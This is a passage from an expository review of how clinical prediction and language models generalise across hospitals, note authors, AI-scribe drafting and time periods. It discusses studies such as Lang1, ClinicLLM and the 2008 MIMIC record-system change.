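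Text extraction worked almost as well at Michigan as at Penn. Agreement was 0.89 at Michigan and 0.90 at Penn for seizure frequency, and 0.87 and 0.88 for the date of the last seizure. The mix of cases can't have hidden a large drop this time, because similar shares of notes stated a frequency, 33% at Michigan and 36% at Penn. But a Michigan neurologist scored the models' answers by reading them, which may have been more lenient than comparing them with labels made in advance.

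Agreement on seizure freedom fell by 0.12. The passage the software selected lacked some of the relevant information in 15% of the notes, which may explain part of this drop.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the note writer's specialty affected the models' performance more than the hospital did. The text extraction results support this. The evidence for seizure freedom is weak, because the loss of 0.12 between hospitals is not clearly smaller than the loss of 0.17 between care teams. With 100 notes in each group, each figure could be off by about 0.09 through chance alone.

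### A larger model without finetuning

The Penn group then tested Llama 2, a general-purpose language model with 13 billion parameters, without finetuning it on specialists' notes. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares its accuracy on the seizure-freedom question with that of the finetuned model, whose scores differ slightly from those in the earlier study. The first column of figures shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

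| Author of the notes | Most common answer | Finetuned model | Llama 2, not finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 62% | 84% | 74% |
| Other neurologists | 47% | 67% | 76% |
| Non-neurologists | 35% | 52% | 49% |

Llama 2 did worse than the finetuned model on specialists' notes but better on other neurologists' notes. Both models did poorly on non-neurologists' notes, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

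Ojemann and colleagues suggest that finetuning on specialists' notes improves a model's performance on those notes but makes it less useful on others. That may be right, but Llama 2 is also far larger and was trained on a much broader range of text. To isolate the effect of finetuning, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it on all three groups of notes.

Llama 2's accuracy on specialists' notes ranged from 50% to 74%, depending on which of four prompts it was given. The best prompt stated the date of the note separately, before the note itself, which probably helped the model work out how long ago a seizure had happened. The smaller model had to be finetuned on 420 labelled notes before it was significantly better than Llama 2 on specialists' notes.

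Llama 2 is now badly out of date. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 models could find 29 conditions in 380 notes. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no usable answer to 31% of the questions and had an F1 of 45%, compared with 72.5% for Llama 3.3. Even the newest models in that test are old by late 2026, so Llama 2's 49% on non-neurologists' notes is weak evidence of what current models can do.

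Many tests of newer models include only one hospital or a few kinds of author, so it is harder to tell whether these models have closed the performance gap between notes from different care teams. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models* (Fang, Holgate and colleagues, 2025) used 280 letters from one London hospital. *MedSlice* (2025), which finetuned models to divide notes into sections, covered notes by doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but not physiotherapists, occupational therapists or nutritionists.

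### Training on several specialties

Including several specialties in the training data might help. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each sentence named a disease from oncology, cardiology or lung medicine, and the model classified whether the patient had the disease, didn't have it or might have it.

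The researchers trained seven models, one on each specialty, one on each pair of specialties and one on all three, using roughly the same number of sentences for each. They tested every model on seven matching test sets. For models trained on a single specialty, the mean AUROC was 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on mixtures that included it and 0.83 on other specialties. On every test set, average performance rose with the number of specialties in the training data. Since the training sets were about the same size, the variety of specialties must have helped.

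But when a model is trained on more specialties, its training data is also more likely to include the one it is tested on. The averages therefore don't show that variety helps with a specialty missing from the training data. The study also defined specialty by the disease in the sentence, not the writer's profession, so it is better evidence about a change of topic than about a change of care team.

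Khambete and colleagues also found that AUROC was higher when the training and test sentences were closer in meaning. This similarity explained about a third of the variation in AUROC for definite diagnoses and almost none for uncertain ones. A hospital can therefore treat low similarity as a sign that a model may do badly on a team's notes, but measuring similarity can't replace testing the model on those notes.

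The same word can mean different things in different specialties. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect language that stigmatises patients. In notes about births at Mount Sinai in New York, "difficult" could be a neutral description of the delivery. In Boston discharge notes from many specialties, it could describe the patient, as in "a difficult historian", meaning someone who gives a poor account of their illness.

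The best model trained on the birth notes had an F1 of 0.96 on other birth notes and 0.66 on the Boston notes. A model trained on the Boston notes scored 0.80 there and 0.71 on the birth notes. Landi and colleagues infer that variety of specialties matters more than the hospital, but their comparison changed both at once, as they acknowledge. The sampling also differed. The researchers chose passages by searching for 55 words, and took five Boston passages for each word. Thirteen of those words never occurred in the birth notes, so nearly a quarter of the Boston test used words absent from the training data of the birth-note model.

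### Notes drafted by AI scribes

Clinicians' notes are changing because many clinicians now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for them to edit. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. When clinicians adopt scribes at different times, a hospital's notes change gradually, so a developer cannot separate old notes from new by a single date.

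Notes from a single AI scribe can still vary a good deal between clinicians, because clinicians edit the drafts very differently. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes in 71,173 note sections from a Californian health system. Overall, the clinicians cut both everyday and medical terms by more than a quarter. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyse, 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms per section as most of their colleagues, and four left the drafts' terms unchanged.

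Editing also changes how certain a note sounds. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 note sections, clinicians added words such as "possibly" where the draft passage had none, and in 3,135 they removed all such words. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". A model that sorts diagnoses into "yes", "no" and "maybe" depends on these words, so its answers could change with how carefully a clinician edits.

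AI scribes may also change a model's ratings of similar patients. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes written with an AI scribe averaged 13,629 characters, compared with 7,932 for notes from the same period written without any scribe. GPT-4o, a language model, rated the psychiatric symptoms in each note. Its ratings were higher for the AI-scribed notes in all six categories, although patients in both groups had the same average score on a standard depression questionnaire.

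The diagnosis codes differed in the opposite direction. Clinicians recorded a depression code at 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% of visits without one. A model that learned to predict these codes from older notes might overestimate depression in AI-scribed notes. But the study was not randomised, and slightly fewer patients in the AI-scribe group had an earlier depression diagnosis. The scribes may also have recorded real symptoms that doctors used to leave out.

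AI scribes affect notes differently in different settings. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that notes became longer but recorded fewer symptom variables, partly because doctors had not said their examination findings aloud. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between patients and clinicians.

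Of these comparisons, only those between drafts and final notes use the same visits. Having several writers document the same visit would better isolate the effect of the writer, much as SCORPION includes scans of the same tissue from five machines. According to UW Medicine (2026), researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurse care managers. HealthDay (2026) reports that the AI notes got lower quality scores in all five cases. The same design could show whether a model extracts the same facts from each note about a visit, though five visits would be too few to measure this well.

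AI-written text can also affect the models that later read the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries into the records of 300 intensive-care patients and had seven language models summarise each patient's hospital stay. The models' summaries were slightly but consistently worse than when the inserted text was the same amount of copied human writing. The AI's choice of what to include or leave out seems to have mattered more than its style, because copied notes that an AI had only reworded did no measurable harm.

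In a second experiment, the researchers added a possible diagnosis that the record didn't support. The main model repeated it in 25% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16% when it doesn't. Standard quality scores didn't reveal these errors. A doctor reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the doctor thought five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

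## Language models finetuned on one hospital system's notes

A hospital can finetune a language model on its own notes or on notes from elsewhere. Its own notes resemble those the model will process later, but a small hospital may have only a few thousand with a known outcome. A whole hospital system may have hundreds of thousands, but they are about other patients and were written by other clinicians. Researchers at New York University (NYU) compared these sources using notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York.

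### Readmission at four hospitals

In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested ClinicLLM, a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge. Its input is the history and physical, a note that clinicians write early in the stay. ClinicLLM is a BERT network with 109 million parameters, pretrained on the hospital system's unlabelled notes. The researchers finetuned it on 161,773 labelled notes from four unnamed hospitals, dated December 2012 to June 2021. AUROC was 0.769 on a random test sample from the same period and 0.736 on notes about new patients from the following six months.

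On the temporal test, the model's AUROC was 0.746 and 0.730 at the two largest hospitals, 0.699 at hospital 3 and 0.512, barely better than chance, at hospital 4. Hospitals 3 and 4 supplied only 5% of the finetuning notes, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the score at hospital 4, because the model scored 0.709 there on the random test, about the same as at hospital 3. The model did badly only on hospital 4's later patients, so either something at the hospital changed in 2021 or its new patients were unlike its earlier ones. Chance may also have contributed. If hospital 4 had the same share of the test notes as of the finetuning notes, the temporal test included only about 60 of its readmissions, and the AUROC there could be off by about 0.08.

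Differences between patient groups were also large.

| Patient group | Finetuning notes | Readmitted | AUROC, temporal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 0.81 |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 0.65 |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 0.76 |
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 0.65 |
| Least chronic illness | 110,258 | 9.4% | 0.75 |
| Most chronic illness | 4,525 | 33.0% | 0.58 |

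A lack of notes can't explain the low score for patients over 60, who had more notes than any other age group. The groups with low scores overlap, since older people tend to have more illnesses and US government insurance covers people from age 65. Patients within each of these groups may also resemble one another more, which lowers AUROC.

The model also beat random guessing by less for the sickest patients on AUPRC, which roughly averages PPV over all thresholds. Rahman and colleagues point out that AUPRC was higher for the patients with the most chronic illness (0.43) than for those with the least (0.24). But random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the readmission rate, which is 0.33 in the first group and 0.09 in the second.

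The researchers tested several explanations for the uneven results. When they finetuned the model on equal numbers of notes from the two largest hospitals, it still did better at hospital 1, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. AUROC rose most between 100 and 1,000 notes and more slowly after 10,000. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the words of a text less accurately. In the temporal test, perplexity was between 2.97 and 3.07 at all four hospitals, so unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the failure at hospital 4.

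Finally, Rahman and colleagues grouped similar notes into four clusters. Age, number of chronic illnesses and note length distinguished the clusters best, and they count all three among the factors that affect generalisation. Length could well matter, because the model uses only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each note. But the analysis predicted which cluster a note belonged to, not whether the model was wrong about it, so it is weak evidence about the causes of errors. The clusters were also spread fairly evenly across the hospitals, so they can't explain much of the difference in performance between hospitals.

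### Local notes, similar notes and clusters

Rahman and colleagues then compared three alternatives to finetuning one model on all the notes. The first was local finetuning, which gave each hospital a model finetuned only on its own notes. The second, tried only for the two small hospitals, added notes from the other hospitals. They chose notes whose features were about as close to the small hospital's notes as two notes about the same patient usually are to each other, which gave each small hospital more than 100,000 notes for finetuning. The third was a separate model for each of the four clusters. These are the AUROCs on the temporal test.

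| Hospital | Its own finetuning notes | All notes | Local notes only | Similar notes added | By cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | not tested | 0.700 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | not tested | 0.665 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.679 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Local finetuning did best at three of the four hospitals. The reported gains of 0.25% to 11.74% are relative, and correspond to AUROC increases of 0.002 to 0.060. The largest gain was at hospital 4, where the test set was probably small and the AUROC after finetuning, 0.572, was still too low to be of much use.

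Local finetuning improved calibration more. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.27 to 0.08 at hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at hospital 4. A hospital might get much of this benefit by recalibrating the shared model instead, which the study didn't try.

Adding similar notes raised AUROC on the random test, from 0.712 to 0.751 at hospital 3 and from 0.709 to 0.748 at hospital 4, but lowered it at both hospitals on the temporal test. A team that tested only on a random split would have wrongly chosen to add them.

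The cluster models may be somewhat better than they look. Rahman and colleagues calculated AUROC within each cluster and averaged the results. This average leaves out the easy comparisons between patients in different clusters. Those comparisons raise the shared model's AUROC, as they did in the pooled X-ray test.

### Lang1 and three test periods

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a much larger family of models built at NYU, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models from scratch to predict the next token in web pages and in 180 million NYU notes from 2003 to 2023. This first stage, pretraining, needs no labels.

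They also built a benchmark, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. Its five tasks are to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the patient's burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer will refuse to pay. For four of the tasks, the finetuning notes run from 2013 to May 2021, and the three test sets are a random sample from the same years, notes from June to December 2021, and notes from 2024. The insurance data start in May 2021 and are split into their own, shorter periods.

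The researchers split the tests by time to imitate real use. The split also matters because Lang1's pretraining data may include the notes from the two earlier test sets, although without the labels. The 2024 notes are later than all of its training data.

Lang1-1B (1 billion parameters) and NYUTron, the group's earlier model, both predicted readmission less well in late 2021 than on the random test, and less well again in 2024, even though the readmission rate stayed between 10.7% and 11.3% throughout. Some of the 2024 patients had also been in the training data, but this overlap did not inflate Lang1-1B's AUROC, which rose slightly from 0.765 to 0.770 when they were removed. These returning patients were 13 years older on average, and Rahman and colleagues had found older patients harder to predict.

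Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger models trained on more recent notes maintain their performance better over time. When they replaced a collection of notes ending in 2020 with one ending in 2023, the model with 1 billion parameters improved on the 2024 readmission test, but the one with 100 million did not. However, the newer collection also has 14.5 times as many words, more types of notes and notes from before 2011, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from recency. They also measured performance only in 2024, so the results don't show whether it declined more slowly.

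Lang1-1B, which was pretrained on the hospital's notes, predicted poorly until it was finetuned. Its AUROC on the five tasks was between 0.43 and 0.56 before finetuning, and between 0.77 and 0.96 after finetuning on each task separately. Labels for a different outcome at the same hospital sometimes helped too. Finetuning on readmission alone raised the AUROC for death from 0.56 to 0.84, but finetuning on insurance denials lowered it to 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

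### New York notes for a Boston hospital

To test the models outside NYU, Jiang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, an intensive-care dataset from Boston. They finetuned Lang1-1B and Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model of the same size, on either NYU or Boston notes, then tested every version on Boston notes. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Task in Boston | Lang1-1B, NYU notes | Lang1-1B, Boston notes | Llama 3.2 1B, NYU notes | Llama 3.2 1B, Boston notes |
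|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death in hospital | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

For Lang1-1B, the source of the finetuning notes made little difference, and all three gaps are within the margin of error. Its readmission score in Boston was 0.664, which is 0.10 lower than in New York, but finetuning on Boston's own notes recovered only 0.013 of that drop. Most of the drop is probably because readmission is harder to predict for the Boston patients, all of whom had been in intensive care. Comparing a borrowed model with a locally finetuned one therefore gives a hospital a better measure of what it loses by borrowing than comparing the model's scores at the two hospitals.

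Llama did better on every task when finetuned on the NYU notes than on the Boston notes. NYU had 8.6 times as many notes for readmission and about 74 times as many for the other two tasks, where the advantage was also larger. When the researchers cut the NYU readmission set to the size of the Boston one, 42,180 notes, Llama did about equally well with either, so for this model the advantage came from the number of notes rather than which hospital system they came from.

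Finetuning Lang1-1B on 42,180 local notes from Boston worked at least as well as finetuning it on 362,259 from New York. This is probably because Lang1 had already learned to read clinical notes in pretraining, so it had less to gain from a large number of examples and could make better use of local ones. Results for ClinicLLM, which was also pretrained on clinical notes, are consistent with this explanation. At the two small hospitals, finetuning it on a few thousand local notes worked better than using 161,773 pooled ones. Neither study tested finetuning on the large set first and then on the local one.

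Finetuning on local notes helps more when the local hospital differs more from the source of the original training notes. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, finetuned four medical models on public American notes to mark problems, tests and treatments in a text. The models' F1 was 0.84 to 0.87 on other American notes but 0.58 to 0.71 on notes from a Pakistani hospital network. When the researchers finetuned the same models on part of a set of just 200 labelled Pakistani notes, F1 on the rest of the set rose to between 0.78 and 0.83, but these models' F1 on American notes was only 0.42 to 0.62.

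A finetuned model sometimes loses little performance at a distant hospital. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a 24-billion-parameter model finetuned on notes from a sleep clinic in Bern had an F1 of 0.92 there and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from Boston.

### Smoking history at over 100 Veterans Affairs sites

A model can make more errors at one hospital than at another because the hospitals' notes differ, even if it handles each type of note equally well at both. Suppose that 30% of notes at hospital A and 10% at hospital B contain text inserted from a template, and that a model misreads a fifth of such notes at both. It will make this error in 6% of A's notes and 2% of B's. If templates were equally common at both hospitals and the model misread them more often at B, it would have failed to generalise.

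*Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* applies this distinction to smoking history in notes from more than 100 sites of the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system and in MIMIC-III, a dataset from Boston. The researchers rewrote the model's prompt to address errors they had observed, instead of relying on finetuning. F1 with the new prompt was 0.86 on VA notes and 0.85 on MIMIC-III notes. They then reviewed 2,955 notes with the model's answers and recorded the errors and the "hazards", their term for features of the notes that could cause errors.

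The scores were nearly equal, but the errors differed between the institutions. The VA notes had more errors from templates because they contained more templated text. Other errors occurred where the task's rules conflicted with patterns the model had learned in pretraining. These errors were more frequent at the institution that had not been used to adapt the model, even though such conflicts were about equally common at both, so the researchers count them as a true failure to generalise. A hospital could reduce template errors by removing templated text before the model reads the note, but reducing the other errors requires a change to the prompt or the model.

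The system would have identified 59% of veterans who later developed lung cancer as eligible for screening, compared with 8% for the VA's current tools. This comparison doesn't show how many other veterans the system would have wrongly identified as eligible.

Differences in writing style between hospitals can also make a model seem to perform worse than it does. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) tested a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. A model trained at another site scored 36% lower than one trained at the test site on overlap with the doctors' exact words, but only 8% lower on similarity of meaning.

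Conversely, a good overall result can hide a dangerous gap. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, language models did well overall across different collections of notes, but Llama 3.3 70B found every case of suicidal ideation in one collection and only 80% of cases in another.

### Local finetuning and newer general-purpose models

A hospital can also use a large general-purpose model without finetuning it. The March 2026 revision of the Lang1 paper (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title as the original, gives average AUROCs for the five tasks in 2024.

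| Model | Parameters | Finetuned on NYU notes | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes, through small added components | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Yes | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | No | 0.595 |

The low figure for Llama 3.2 1B is misleading because it appears to come from finetuning on all five tasks at once, which worked badly for that model. In the 2025 version, Llama finetuned on each task separately averaged about 0.83. That puts Lang1 about 0.03 ahead of a general-purpose model of the same size. Finetuning on the hospital's labels helped far more than pretraining on its notes. Pretraining Lang1-1B cost about $180,000, and many hospitals might do better to spend that money on labels.

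Finetuning on local labels also helped more on some tasks than others. For death in hospital, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 without finetuning, only 0.017 below Lang1-1B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published medical literature and hospital notes describe much the same signs of approaching death. Finetuning helped most with insurance denials, where Lang1-1B beat the best model without finetuning by 0.24. Denials depend on insurers' decisions, which a model is unlikely to learn from general text.

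GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are old by late 2026, and the researchers had to estimate GPT-4o's probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, which probably lowered its AUROC. Comparisons with newer models are mixed. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) finetuned small models to suggest diagnoses. The best was 68.8% accurate, compared with 74.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without finetuning. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a finetuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety, just above GPT-5.6-luna (0.806) and below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). That test used social media posts, so it is only indirect evidence about hospital notes.

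Hasheminasab and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, an even older model, had an F1 of 0.91 on the Pakistani notes without finetuning, higher than any of the locally finetuned models. This comparison is doubtful because the researchers may have calculated GPT-3.5's scores differently. Its recall equals its accuracy to four decimal places in every test, which is not true of the other models. The locally finetuned models had higher accuracy, at 0.93 to 0.95 compared with 0.91 for GPT-3.5.

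*MedSlice* reports that small models finetuned on fewer than 500 notes did better than proprietary models at a narrow task, dividing notes into sections. On 50 notes from another institution, the finetuned Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.82 for one type of section and 0.87 for the other.

All of these 2026 comparisons are between a small finetuned model and a large one that wasn't finetuned. None tests a frontier model before and after finetuning on a hospital's notes, so they can't show how much finetuning would improve such a model.

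A hospital may be able to keep some of the benefit of an older clinical model when it adopts a new general-purpose one. In *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, Ronaghi and Stanwyck (2026) used the older model to adjust which words the new one generated, without any further training. On six clinical tasks, the combination did better than either model alone.

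## One hospital's intensive-care records over a decade

The tests of the Epic sepsis model varied both the hospital and the time period. To isolate the effect of time, researchers compare different years at the same hospital. Many have used MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019.

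Both databases hide the real dates to protect patients. MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. The order of events within one patient's stay stays correct, but nobody can tell whether one patient came before another, so researchers who used the public version had to split the patients at random. MIMIC-IV places each patient in a three-year group, such as 2008 to 2010, which allows only a coarse temporal test.

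### The 2008 change of record system

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got special permission to see the real year of each stay in MIMIC-III. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days. The inputs were 181 kinds of laboratory result and vital sign, and a few demographic facts.

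In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which stored every measurement under a new item number. Heart rate moved from item 211 to item 220045. This was purely a change in measurement, since the switch didn't affect the patients' heart rates. A model trained on the older records had learned to use item 211, but after the switch that item was empty for every patient, and heart rate was in a column that had been empty throughout training.

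Nestor and colleagues tested four kinds of model on each year's data from 2003 onward, retraining them every year on all the earlier data. Two were logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The other two, LSTM and GRU-D, were neural networks that process the hourly measurements in order. The table shows results for predicting death. The largest drop is the difference in AUROC between 2003 and the worst later year.

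| Model | Mean AUROC, raw items | Mean AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the raw items, performance fell abruptly in 2008, and yearly retraining did not quickly restore it. Most of the training patients' records still used the old item numbers, which probably slowed the recovery. Only GRU-D, a model with built-in handling of missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data.

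To remedy this, experts grouped the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts. For example, they put both heart-rate items in one group and three ways of measuring blood glucose in another. The researchers converted the values in each group to the same unit and averaged them. This reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.29 to 0.06 in predicting death and from 0.10 to 0.03 in predicting length of stay.

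Automatic methods worked less well than grouping the items by hand. Using principal component analysis to compress the raw items into 68 combinations gave lower scores than using the raw items. Software that grouped items by matching their names to a medical vocabulary helped the logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not regain their earlier performance. The manual grouping is specific to MIMIC, so another hospital would need its own clinicians to make one.

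A random split would have hidden most of this drop in performance. With raw items, the random forest's AUROC was 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 on later years. Shuffling puts patients from both record systems into the training set, so the training data includes both sets of item numbers. With grouped items, the AUROC was 0.86 on shuffled data and averaged 0.85 on later years.

### Sepsis prediction from 2008 to 2019

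MIMIC-IV leaves out the CareVue records, so it is better suited to studying slower change. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on each later group, the last from 2017 to 2019. The networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

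AUROC fell the most for sepsis prediction, by up to 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). The drops for the other three outcomes were small. Recorded sepsis depends partly on which tests and drugs doctors order, so it may be more sensitive to changes in practice than death is.

The researchers also worked out what the loss would mean for 100 consecutive admissions, 11 of them with sepsis. In 2017 to 2019, the old model would miss about one more of those 11 patients than it had in 2008 to 2010. For a hospital with 2,000 intensive-care admissions a year, that would mean about 20 more missed cases each year.

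Guo and colleagues then tried two families of methods designed to make models more robust to shift. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training patients, whatever year they come from. In **domain generalisation**, the developer also divides the labelled data by period. Many versions penalise the model when its internal features differ between periods, or when the best rule for turning those features into predictions does. Developers hope that a pattern that held in every past period will also hold in the next.

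**Unsupervised domain adaptation** adds records from the period in which the hospital will use the model. These records don't need outcomes, which helps because recent patients' outcomes are often not yet known. The developer adjusts the features until old and new patients look alike, then trains the model on the old patients, whose outcomes are known. Bouaziz and Chebouba used a similar idea when they penalised an X-ray model for features that revealed the hospital.

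Both families of methods trained models on labelled data from 2008 to 2016, and the models were tested on data from 2017 to 2019. The adaptation methods also used unlabelled records from the test period. Neither family produced more robust models than ordinary training on the same labelled data.

There are several plausible reasons. Ordinary training used data from 2008 to 2016, which already included fairly recent patients, and three of the four outcomes had shifted little, so there was not much to gain. The three groups of years also gave the methods few examples of how medicine changes. Methods that make old and new patients look alike can't correct a change in P(Y given X), because the new records don't include the outcomes needed to estimate the new risk. As with images from different scanners, they can also fail when prevalence has changed, since they may match some sick patients with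 well ones.

Matching may help more when the main change is in coding. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes (ICD-9 to ICD-10) in October 2015. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, performance declined slightly over the years and then fell sharply at the switch. The researchers trained a model to make the distributions of codes before and after the switch more alike, both in the records and in the model's internal features. The model still predicted poorly, with an AUROC of 0.619, and the gains were small: removing either part of the method lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.015.

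### Kidney injury in Veterans Affairs hospitals

Slower change can affect calibration alone, as it did with EuroSCORE. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven kinds of model to predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. They trained the models on admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested each over the next nine years.

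All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but they all increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If a model had kept predicting an average of 7.7%, it would have predicted 124 cases for every 100 that occurred. If only prevalence had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of about 16.5%.

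As the rate of kidney injury fell, patients also became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and they took different medications. Davis and colleagues found that the falling rate was strongly linked to the growing overprediction in all the models. Changes in how the inputs related to the outcome coincided with differences between types of model. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

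One possible reason is that a plain regression gives each input a single weight for every patient, while the other two can learn different rules for different kinds of patient. If the mix of patients changes, a rule that was right only on average becomes wrong. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) repeated the comparison for death within 30 days of admission and found that one type of regression that keeps its weights small drifted about as little as the random forest. Davis concluded that hospitals should check and update regression models more often than the others.

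That advice may not apply to every outcome. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, the ideal value, in later periods, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The two findings can both be true, because a model can overestimate risk on average and still have a slope of 1. A low slope can also come from overfitting in the original training rather than from drift.

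Davis and colleagues recommend updating models when performance changes quickly, instead of only on a fixed yearly or half-yearly schedule. A fixed schedule could have left the Boston models with the wrong item numbers for months in 2008, whereas the regressions for kidney injury needed gradual correction over years.

### Which years to train on

A developer who retrains a model can use all past data or only recent data. Recent patients resemble future ones more closely, but there are fewer of them. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) compared the two options in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, using a method called EMDOT. For each year, they trained a model only on data that would have been available by then, and tested it on data from that year and every later one. This shows how a model's performance changes in the years after training, which a single test on the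 following year can't.

They used six sources of data. The recent window covered the last four months of the COVID-19 data and the last four years of everything else. They also drew random samples of the same size as the recent window from the full history, to separate the effect of sample size from that of the data's age.

| Data | Recent window compared with all history |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, United States | Better, however old the model was |
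| COVID-19 deaths, southwestern Pennsylvania | Worse |
| Intensive-care deaths (MIMIC-IV), deaths among liver transplant candidates, Boston chest X-rays | Similar or slightly better at first, worse as the model aged |
| Five-year survival, breast and lung cancer | Similar at first, much worse after 8 to 22 years |
| Five-year survival, colon cancer | Similar throughout |

In MIMIC-IV, the transplant data, the X-rays and the Pennsylvania data, the advantage of using the full history seems to come from having more patients. When the researchers cut the full history to the size of the recent window, the advantage mostly disappeared. The national COVID-19 data had 941,140 patients and few inputs, so even a short window was large enough, and the disease was changing quickly.

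For breast and lung cancer, models trained on a small sample of the full history still did better in later years than models trained on the recent window, so training-set size can't explain the difference. In 1983, the lung cancer registry added a set of codes for the extent of disease. It replaced them with a second set in 1988 and dropped that set in 2003. Models trained only on data from after 1988 relied heavily on the second set, and their AUROC fell when it was dropped. Models whose training data included patients from before 1988 had learned to predict without those codes and avoided the drop in AUROC.

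Old data can therefore protect a model against the loss of an input, but they didn't help the raw-item models in Boston, because no earlier patient had measurements recorded under the new item numbers.

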